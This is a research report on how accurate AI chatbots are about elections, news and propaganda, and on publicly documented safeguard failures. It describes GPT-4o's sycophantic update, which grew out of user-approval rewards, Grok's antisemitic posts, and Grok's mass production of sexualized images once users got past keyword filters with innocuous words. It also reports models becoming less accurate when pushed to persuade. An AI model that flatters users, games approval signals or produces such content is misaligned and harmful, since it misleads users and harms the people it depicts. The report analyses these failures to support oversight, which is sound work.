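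When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the replies were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the study for the American public radio network NPR. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that part of the study ran through its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results with and without that interface, but only in an internal comparison. Claude was also among the least accurate chatbots in a separate Washington Post test, so the interface probably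 doesn't fully explain its errors. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

OpenAI objected that the experiment was meant to draw out a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is weak for questions copied from Google's autocomplete, but it fits NPR's own test better. NPR reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After the reporters said they were in a hurry and pressed two or three times, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. Those chatbots failed to follow a rule against recommending candidates, though their lists could have been entirely accurate.

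States United checked answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews against official state websites. In September and October 2025, it found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of those from AI Overviews. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 answers (0%). The two rounds aren't directly comparable, because the second used more types of question and fewer states. At least 79 of the 402 answers were also just lists of links, which could hardly contain a false statement. Even a true error rate of nearly 1% could produce no errors in the remaining 320 or so.

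The answers were also often incomplete. Asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. A list of four out of nine candidates contains no false statement, but a reader will probably assume it is complete. Innovating for the Public Good's graders might have called such a list misleading, while States United coded it as accurate but incomplete. So ChatGPT didn't necessarily get worse between States United's 0% in the winter and the one in ten in October. The questions, states and grading rules all changed, and the later test took place close to deadlines.

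Results elsewhere have been worse. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that before the Scottish election of May 2026, researchers found that chatbots answered 34% of questions about the election incorrectly and sometimes gave the wrong date for it.

### Three thousand voter guides

In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) gave six chatbots addresses from every county in the United States and asked for a guide to all the races and candidates on the ballot there. They analyzed more than 3,000 guides.

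Every address has a race for the House of Representatives, so every guide should name a congressional district. The chatbots named no district in 48% of guides, and 22% of the districts they did name were wrong. About 11% of all guides therefore gave the wrong district, and about 41% gave the right one. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, mistakes the missing districts for wrong ones and reports a "nearly 48-percent error rate".

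These rates are higher than the 13.9% for voting logistics partly because the chatbot has to place a particular address on a district map, and few web pages state the district for a given street. Several states had also redrawn their districts since the last election, so many older pages were wrong. A registration deadline, by contrast, is the same across a state, and many websites publish it.

A guide also makes many claims, and a single mistake makes it unreliable. If each claim has a 97% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, a guide with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰). Some of the mistakes were large. ChatGPT added a US Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed two candidates for state offices in Wyoming as opponents in the Senate race.

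Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but mainly because they usually gave no district. Laboratory tests show the same trade-off between knowledge and guessing. Whether giving no district is better than guessing depends on what the chatbot provides instead. When States United asked where to vote, 88.2% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the state's election website, where a voter could look up the address. Only 33.6% of its answers to other questions did so. A guide that leaves out the district is useful if it links to the official lookup tool. If it doesn't mention the omission, a voter may think there is no House race.

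Most of the guides did carry a warning or a referral to official tools, often underneath hundreds of words of confident detail.

### Questions about the news

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The topics ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere.

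The daily repetition matters because a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. If it gets a question wrong one day in seven, an auditor who asks once will usually miss the problem. But asking every day doesn't add new subjects. Even with about 1,540 answers from each chatbot over ten weeks, replacing a single question with an easier or harder one could change the overall error rate by up to 4.5 percentage points.

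A separate analysis that Full Fact (2026) published in August had less encouraging results. Multiple chatbots gave misinformation when its journalist asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online, both before and after Full Fact published its own checks. The charity chose these questions because the claims were new and misleading, so we should expect more failures than on settled matters. The errors made after the checks were published are more worrying, because a web search could by then have found a correct answer.

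The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a much larger test in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% figure is the right one to compare with other measurements of false answers, because the 45% also includes answers that were accurate but credited the wrong source. Broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots use their work, but they are also well placed to know what their own reports said.

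### When the user wants a falsehood

NewsGuard's best-known figures combine chatbots' failures of validation, such as wrongly confirming a rumor, with their failures of moderation, such as writing a fake news article on request. The fake article is a moderation failure because the user already knows that it will be false.

In 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false stories from Russian propaganda, using a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt for each story, which produced 570 answers. Its analysts graded an answer as misinformation if it presented the story as fact, and used a separate grade for answers that repeated the story with a warning. The chatbots repeated the stories 31.75% of the time, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reports that the chatbots also failed to recognize sites with names such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda.

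NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) gives their failure rate as 18% in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The rate probably rose partly because chatbots had begun to search the web for current news and to answer questions they would once have declined. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that some answers relied on low-quality outlets or confused established publications with Russian imitations. None of the ten companies replied to NewsGuard's request for comment. The 31.75% figure isn't comparable with these rates, because it comes from a test on Russian stories alone.

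NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a more informative test. NPR and NewsGuard put false stories from Russia, China and Iran to both chatbots and search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated the story as true or didn't challenge a question that assumed it was true. A search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. Even so, the chatbots failed less often, and they mostly debunked the stories. Huo, the reporter, found that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

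This test comes closest to showing whether people would have been better informed without the chatbot. For well-known foreign propaganda, it seems they would not have been. The test doesn't cover health advice or voting rules, where the usual alternative might be a doctor or an election office.

Chatbots have a worse record when users deliberately ask for false content. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) describes an August investigation in which the biggest chatbots still produced convincing fake news, and ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate. Users could also write such articles by hand, so the harm depends on whether the chatbot makes them easier to produce or more convincing, and on how many people read them. Tests that examine only the chatbot's reply don't measure these factors.

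### Planted and partisan websites

Propagandists can get chatbots to pick up a page from an unpopular site, as long as the page matches the question better than the other search results.

The Pravda network is the best-known attempt. It began in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it has about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. NewsGuard counted at least 207 false claims on these sites. In early 2025 it tested ten chatbots, which repeated the network's arguments about a third of the time. But the network republishes Russian propaganda that also appears in many other outlets, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found it elsewhere. The test also covered only subjects the network had written about, and most people ask chatbots about other things.

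The American examples from 2026 are easier to trace because the chatbots linked to the sites. In a September analysis for Politico, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with prompts connected to 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer described a cited site as partisan.

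| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a partisan site | Number, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages, assuming each chatbot gave the same number of answers. With only 24 answers, ChatGPT's rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. The test is good evidence that ChatGPT cites these sites more than Grok does, but a difference of four answers is too small to show that it cites them more than Copilot does.

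A partisan site can report a candidate's policies accurately, but these answers may still mislead because the reader doesn't learn that a political group wrote the source. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. NewsGuard has a commercial interest here, since it sells a browser extension that puts reliability ratings next to chatbots' sources.

Innovating for the Public Good's much lower figure doesn't contradict NewsGuard's, because NewsGuard counted answers and the nonprofit counted citations. When the nonprofit's researchers asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, partisan outlets made up 8.3% of the citations. Each answer had about ten citations, so if partisan links were scattered at random, about 59% of answers would contain at least one. Real links probably cluster, which would lower that percentage.

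When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of ten similar sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close race, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

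Researchers call a subject with few reliable sources a data void, and ISD's earlier work suggests that propagandists look for such subjects. Data voids would explain why chatbots did well on famous Russian falsehoods, which many fact-checkers have covered, and badly on a House race in Michigan, where few newspapers are likely to have compared the candidates on affordability. Chatbots can also give wrong answers on these subjects when no one has planted false information. In the Washington Post's test, ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, because it relied on a small site whose content is largely AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it.

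A lack of good sources can't be the whole explanation, though. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited, even though they searched the same web. How a company ranks and filters its search results evidently matters too, and the company can change that.

Companies can also fill some of the voids. By October 20, ChatGPT was using voting information that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). That should help it answer questions about deadlines and polling places, but not about which candidate cares most about affordability.

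### From an error rate to a number of people

Multiplying an audit's error rate by a chatbot's traffic can mislead. Claude got one voting question in three wrong, but this doesn't imply that a million American conversations with Claude contain 333,000 wrong answers.

But almost none of those conversations are about voting. Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations in late September. It gave no figure for questions about how to vote, but if they were equally rare, 100 of the million conversations would contain one, and Claude would get about 33 of them wrong. In the nonprofit's October sample, about 42% of the errors were serious enough to mislead a voter. At that rate, about 14 of Claude's 33 errors would be that serious, and the first estimate would be too high by a factor of more than 20,000.

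A proper estimate would take each kind of question separately:

wrong answers = (number of people asking question 1 × error rate on question 1) + (the same for question 2) + …

Auditors can measure error rates, but only the companies know how many people ask each question. Surveys are a poor substitute for that data because their estimates vary widely. The Pew Research Center found in October that 8% of voters had used a chatbot for election information, while a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship found that two in five Americans had used AI for it. Even an accurate count of wrong answers would not measure how many people were misled, since some would have checked or ignored the answer they got.

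Audits can also make chatbots seem more reliable than they are. An audit in English would underestimate the problems of Spanish speakers, and short, clear test questions might be easier to answer than the muddled ones people ask.

Unrepresentative questions matter much less when auditors compare products. If every chatbot gets the same questions and the same graders, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between one in three and one in ten, though it might explain a smaller one. Auditors can also prove that a fault exists with a single example. They don't need to survey traffic to show that ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and the company can't defend that answer by calling the question unfair.

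Outside audits can also get faults fixed. After the Washington Post contacted the companies, Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change how ChatGPT responded to such requests. The owner of the Georgia site corrected his page. These fixes help voters, but published error rates may no longer apply to the current product.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional tests. Occasional tests can miss changes like those States United's researchers encountered partway through their work. Around February 2, 2026, Google began replacing its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. It went back to summaries on some later days, then switched to links again.

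## Documented failures of deployed safeguards

An outside audit can show that a chatbot gave a bad answer, but rarely which safeguard failed or why. Someone with access to the system has to explain that. Operators or regulators have done so for three large failures since April 2025: a ChatGPT update that flattered users, a day of antisemitic posts by Grok, and large numbers of sexualized images that Grok made of real people.

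Cases like these show how particular checks fail and how quickly the results reach people, but they are a poor guide to how common failure is. Journalists have nothing to report when a filter stops an antisemitic post, and a small failure may never be explained publicly. Nobody outside the companies can count how often the safeguards worked.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness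 at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

The fault came from training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but a user who asks whether her father can stop taking insulin might well give a thumbs-up to an answer that says he can, because it is good news and she doesn't know it is false.

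OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score on user approval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if approval has 25% of the weight | 0.73 | 0.60 |
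| Total if approval has 50% of the weight | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Suppose two separate changes each shift 25% of the weight to user approval. Training favors the flattering reply when both are in place, but a developer who tests either one alone will find that it still favors the honest reply.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the update before launch. Automated tests of skills and behavior mostly looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused mainly on harm by malicious users, a group that doesn't include people who simply want praise for a bad idea. In a trial with a small number of users (an A/B test), people seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence that the update was sound, because the trial largely measured whether users were pleased, and the model's flaw was that its answers were too focused on pleasing them.

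The fourth check, in which experienced staff spent time talking to the model, came closest to working. Some testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though none specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

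By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in wide use for about four days.

According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. They would have sent about 2 billion messages a day, based on the ratio of messages to users that OpenAI reported that August. Most of the replies were probably harmless, since flattery does little damage when someone asks for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, but OpenAI hasn't said how many were harmful.

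Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one. Its later research reflects some of this work. In April 2025 its studies of emotional reliance played no part in launch decisions, but by 2026 it was using deployment simulation to forecast failures that included encouraging emotional reliance.

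### Grok's antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that feeds into @Grok, its account for the Grok chatbot's public replies on X. The update accidentally restored outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to the company's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. As a result, Grok drew on existing X posts even when they contained extremist views, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports. It praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". The code was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account.

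This fault was in the code around the model, so safety-testing the model alone would not have found it. System-level measures usually add protection, but this system-level change made the model's output worse. To catch that kind of error, a developer has to retest the whole product after each change, including changes that seem unrelated to safety.

A filter on Grok's finished posts could have stopped the worst of them, since praise for Hitler is among the easiest kinds of hate speech to recognize. *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes xAI as saying that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts "since being made aware of the content". Either Grok had no such filter before or the one it had didn't work. xAI also credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly, which suggests that users were catching some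 of the posts a filter should have blocked.

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a somewhat different explanation on July 9. He said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which left it open to manipulation. Both explanations could be true, because users may have provoked some of the posts and the old instructions may have made Grok easier to provoke. Without a reliable count of the posts, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

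xAI removed the code, restructured the system and published Grok's new standing instructions, known as its system prompt. It had tried publication before. In May 2025, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. As Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and made the prompt public. Two months later, harmful instructions reached the model through other code. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders check a chatbot's instructions only if the prompt contains all of them.

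### Millions of sexualized images

The best official account of Grok's third major failure is the Canadian privacy regulator's report, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). @Grok had been able to edit photos on request since about April 2025, and a new image model that July made it better at preserving a person's likeness. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the image and download it or post it on X.

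Users also asked @Grok directly, in public threads, to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results there. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day. The new button was already live for most of the first period, so it can't fully explain the increase. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

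Three groups have estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find sexual images of women and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered an earlier period and counted people in minimal clothing.

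| | Images examined | Share found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, January 1–7 | At least 41% sexualized images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, December 29–January 8 | 65% sexualized images of women, men or children | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000, December 25–January 1 | 53% with people in minimal clothing | No estimate |

The first two totals differ mostly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error matters little, since it is less than one percentage point either way for a sample of 20,000 images. But none of these methods could establish whether the person in a picture had agreed to it. Some users may have edited photos of themselves, as Musk did. The number of images that real people had not consented to was therefore lower than 3 million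 by an unknown amount, but almost certainly very large.

CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 images in its sample. Sampling error is larger for such a small count, giving a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging who looks like a child adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes nonsexual images.

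#### The missing checks

xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had filters on both requests and outputs before the surge, including classifiers that looked for key words such as "child". Users got past them with innocent-sounding words. This is the weakness of any filter that reacts to vocabulary, and it matters more with images, where the harm is in the picture and the request may contain no offensive word at all.

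The companies had also assessed the risks badly. X wrote a privacy assessment for Grok's older image model but didn't update it for the new one until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but not @Grok separately, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach the same features. The regulator disagreed, because @Grok shows its images to everyone who can see the thread.

xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok to make sexual images for blackmail, but it rated the risk as low. Part of its reasoning was that it limited use without an account, so that it could identify and ban the few people who misused the tool. It had not considered that a large number of users might do it at once. Few people were available to notice, either. According to internal documents that the Washington Post reported on, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, as Vergnolle (2026),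 in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out.

#### What changed, and whether it worked

The companies told the regulator that they learned of the problem on December 28, and @Grok posted an apology that day for a sexualized image of two young girls. They began searching for such images and removing them, but xAI didn't restrict the tool until January 8, when it limited @Grok's image tool to paying users and blocked requests to sexualize identifiable people. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualized images covers almost exactly those 11 days.

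The restrictions reduced the share of images on the public account that showed people in minimal clothing, from 53% to about 10% in AI Forensics' sample by January 13 and 14. X told the Canadian regulator that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content. The regulator replied that it was unclear what total X was using. If it was CCDH's average of about 270,000 sexualized images a day, half would be about 135,000.

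Accounts of the private versions of Grok conflict. xAI told the regulator that it extended the block to its app and website on January 14, but Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that both still let users make sexual content in private. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of those could date from before the block, so they are stronger evidence that xAI failed to remove existing deepfakes than that its filter still fails. Reuters tested Grok directly and found that it still made sexualized images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which does not date the test.

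In June 2026, the Canadian regulator found that the companies had broken privacy law and had not shown that their newer safeguards worked. It recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show this. The companies refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and regular checks for images that get past the filters. The privacy commissioner has since asked for the power to issue orders and fines.

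Other regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to close them. Several countries banned Grok in January, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. By October 14 it was still gathering evidence and had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission had not decided its case by December 3, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that if regulators can't enforce the law on sexual images of children, where illegality is clearest, they will struggle with disinformation.

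### Private chats and public posts

Publishing the images caused a large part of the harm. A private chatbot's bad answer has to persuade the user before it can spread, but @Grok posted each picture publicly, and the person harmed was usually not the user. Removing the pictures later was only a partial remedy. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X when CCDH checked on January 15, and some that X had removed could still be reached by direct link.

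Public posting also made the failure much easier to discover and measure. One woman found an altered picture of herself on January 5 and publicly demanded its removal. If the user had made it in the private app and not shared it, she would probably never have known. Researchers could collect @Grok's posts and estimate a total within weeks. Even xAI couldn't give the Canadian regulator a breakdown of harmful images for the private app and website, because it had no reliable way to produce one.

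The companies also acted first where the problem was public. In July 2025, xAI froze @Grok while users could still talk to Grok privately. In January 2026, it restricted the public account six days before the date it gives for restricting the app and website. This order made some sense because the public posts were reaching more people. But public problems didn't always get a fast response. xAI took down the antisemitic Grok within a day but took 11 days to restrict the image tool, although the images were just as public.

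Failures in private chats can come to light quickly if they affect enough people. When an update made ChatGPT overly flattering, users complained and OpenAI reversed it within days. But people who took the flattery as sincere had no reason to complain, so a rarer or more convincing fault could last much longer.

Operators can look for such faults, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. OpenAI has also promised to notify parents when a child seems to be in crisis, but ChatGPT failed to do so in almost all cases in a campaign group's test with simulated children, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). That test is weaker evidence than the three cases above because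 it comes from a critic and no operator or regulator has confirmed the cause.

A regulator with legal powers can also find faults that the public can't easily see. While investigating X over Grok, Ofcom used its formal powers to gather evidence, which revealed that some accounts without a verified adult age could still reach pornography behind X's age gate. The gap was in the social network, not the chatbot, and appeared only under specific conditions. X fixed it immediately.

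## What users believe, do and pass on after a wrong answer

Experiments give fairly good evidence about whether people believe a chatbot's wrong answers, and some about how chatbots affect medical decisions. There is very little direct evidence about what people pass on.

### Learning that a chatbot is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience not to trust a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong. Each student in the study answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, without looking anything up. The student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer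 with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

The third of the four experiments involved 420 students. The fifth question was one that each student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

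| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, student told the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, student not told | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, student told | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, student not told | 19% | 16% |

Students learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were told the right answers. Otherwise, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to their trust, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The woman who asks ChatGPT about her father's insulin is in the same position as the students who weren't told, because ChatGPT doesn't tell her whether its answer was right.

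An earlier experiment asked students questions they were unsure about. Without feedback, about 90% switched to the adviser's answer, whether the adviser had been right or wrong four times before. The adviser was no more persuasive when its new answer was true. However, people notice some falsehoods when they know the subject. In their first conversation, on a question they felt sure about, 84% of students who disagreed with the adviser changed their minds when it argued for the right answer, compared with 57% when it argued for a wrong one.

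The 48% figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT's users believe its mistakes, because the model was trying to persuade the students, who couldn't check its claims and had nothing at stake. A chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may withdraw it when a user objects.

### Confidence, citations and warnings

Every student had read a warning that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, so the experiment can't show how much the warning helped. Many students were clearly still open to persuasion.

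*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific signals on 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person studied a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day. The wrong one gave 500 mg and listed up to 7,400 mg a day for some patients, about three times the correct maximum.

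People rated the accuracy of chatbot answers shown in screenshots on a scale from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Some screenshots also showed how confident the chatbot was. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. A wrong answer labeled high-confidence would therefore look about as accurate as a right answer labeled low-confidence.

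People were slightly more suspicious of medical answers in general, but they were no better at telling the right dose from the wrong one. Icons indicating that the chatbot had sources did not reliably change how accurate people thought the answers were. This is weak evidence against citations because participants saw screenshots and could not open any links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who checked the sources made better decisions about when to rely on the chatbot, although they still relied on it too much.

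*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing supporting passages raised users' trust more than the other explanations tested, but only for factual or technical questions. Users' trust didn't always match the quality of the answer.

*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that general warnings help users spot hallucinations more often. But a warning on every answer may also reduce trust in the correct ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted the chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. In one study that Warren and colleagues describe, highlighting only the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

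### Stated and observed checking

Most people say they check AI answers. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Yet in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants chose factual content from a list of things they "always verify". The two studies used different samples and questions, and it is easier to tick "factual content" on a list than to say you check every answer.

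Studies that watch people work may show their habits better. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners used ChatGPT to make charts, which had an average of 2.4 design flaws. They rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5, and the researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data. People might take more care over a medicine than a chart, but someone asking about an unfamiliar disease is, like these beginners, poorly equipped to spot mistakes.

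### More persuasive and less accurate

Chatbots can also change political opinions, and the methods that make them more persuasive tend to make them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. In conversations averaging nine minutes, 19 language models tried to persuade participants on political issues. A control group had no such conversation.

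Models with only a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average, compared with the control group. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, or 27% more. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, this instruction reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% and raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. A typical user would therefore have read around ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

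An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of the claims. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have persuaded people by being false. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims had no extra effect. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model pushed to supply many facts runs out of facts it can state accurately and adds inaccurate ones. Users are persuaded by the number of claims and mostly can't tell which are wrong.

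Ordinary product changes can also make a chatbot more persuasive and less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so it is unclear whether one shift caused the other.

A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in their opinions remained. They were paid volunteers, however, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot.

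### Talking people out of false beliefs

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This was surprising because many psychologists had thought committed believers would not respond to evidence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since repeated the result in two experiments with 2,193 American adults (*Just the Facts*, 2026). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model replied with counterarguments to that evidence. Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. In the second experiment's control group, which discussed unrelated subjects such as cats and dogs, it fell by only 1.4 points.

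Most people still believe after a drop of this size. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. That is still a large effect for a single conversation, and it also appeared among people with little trust in AI.

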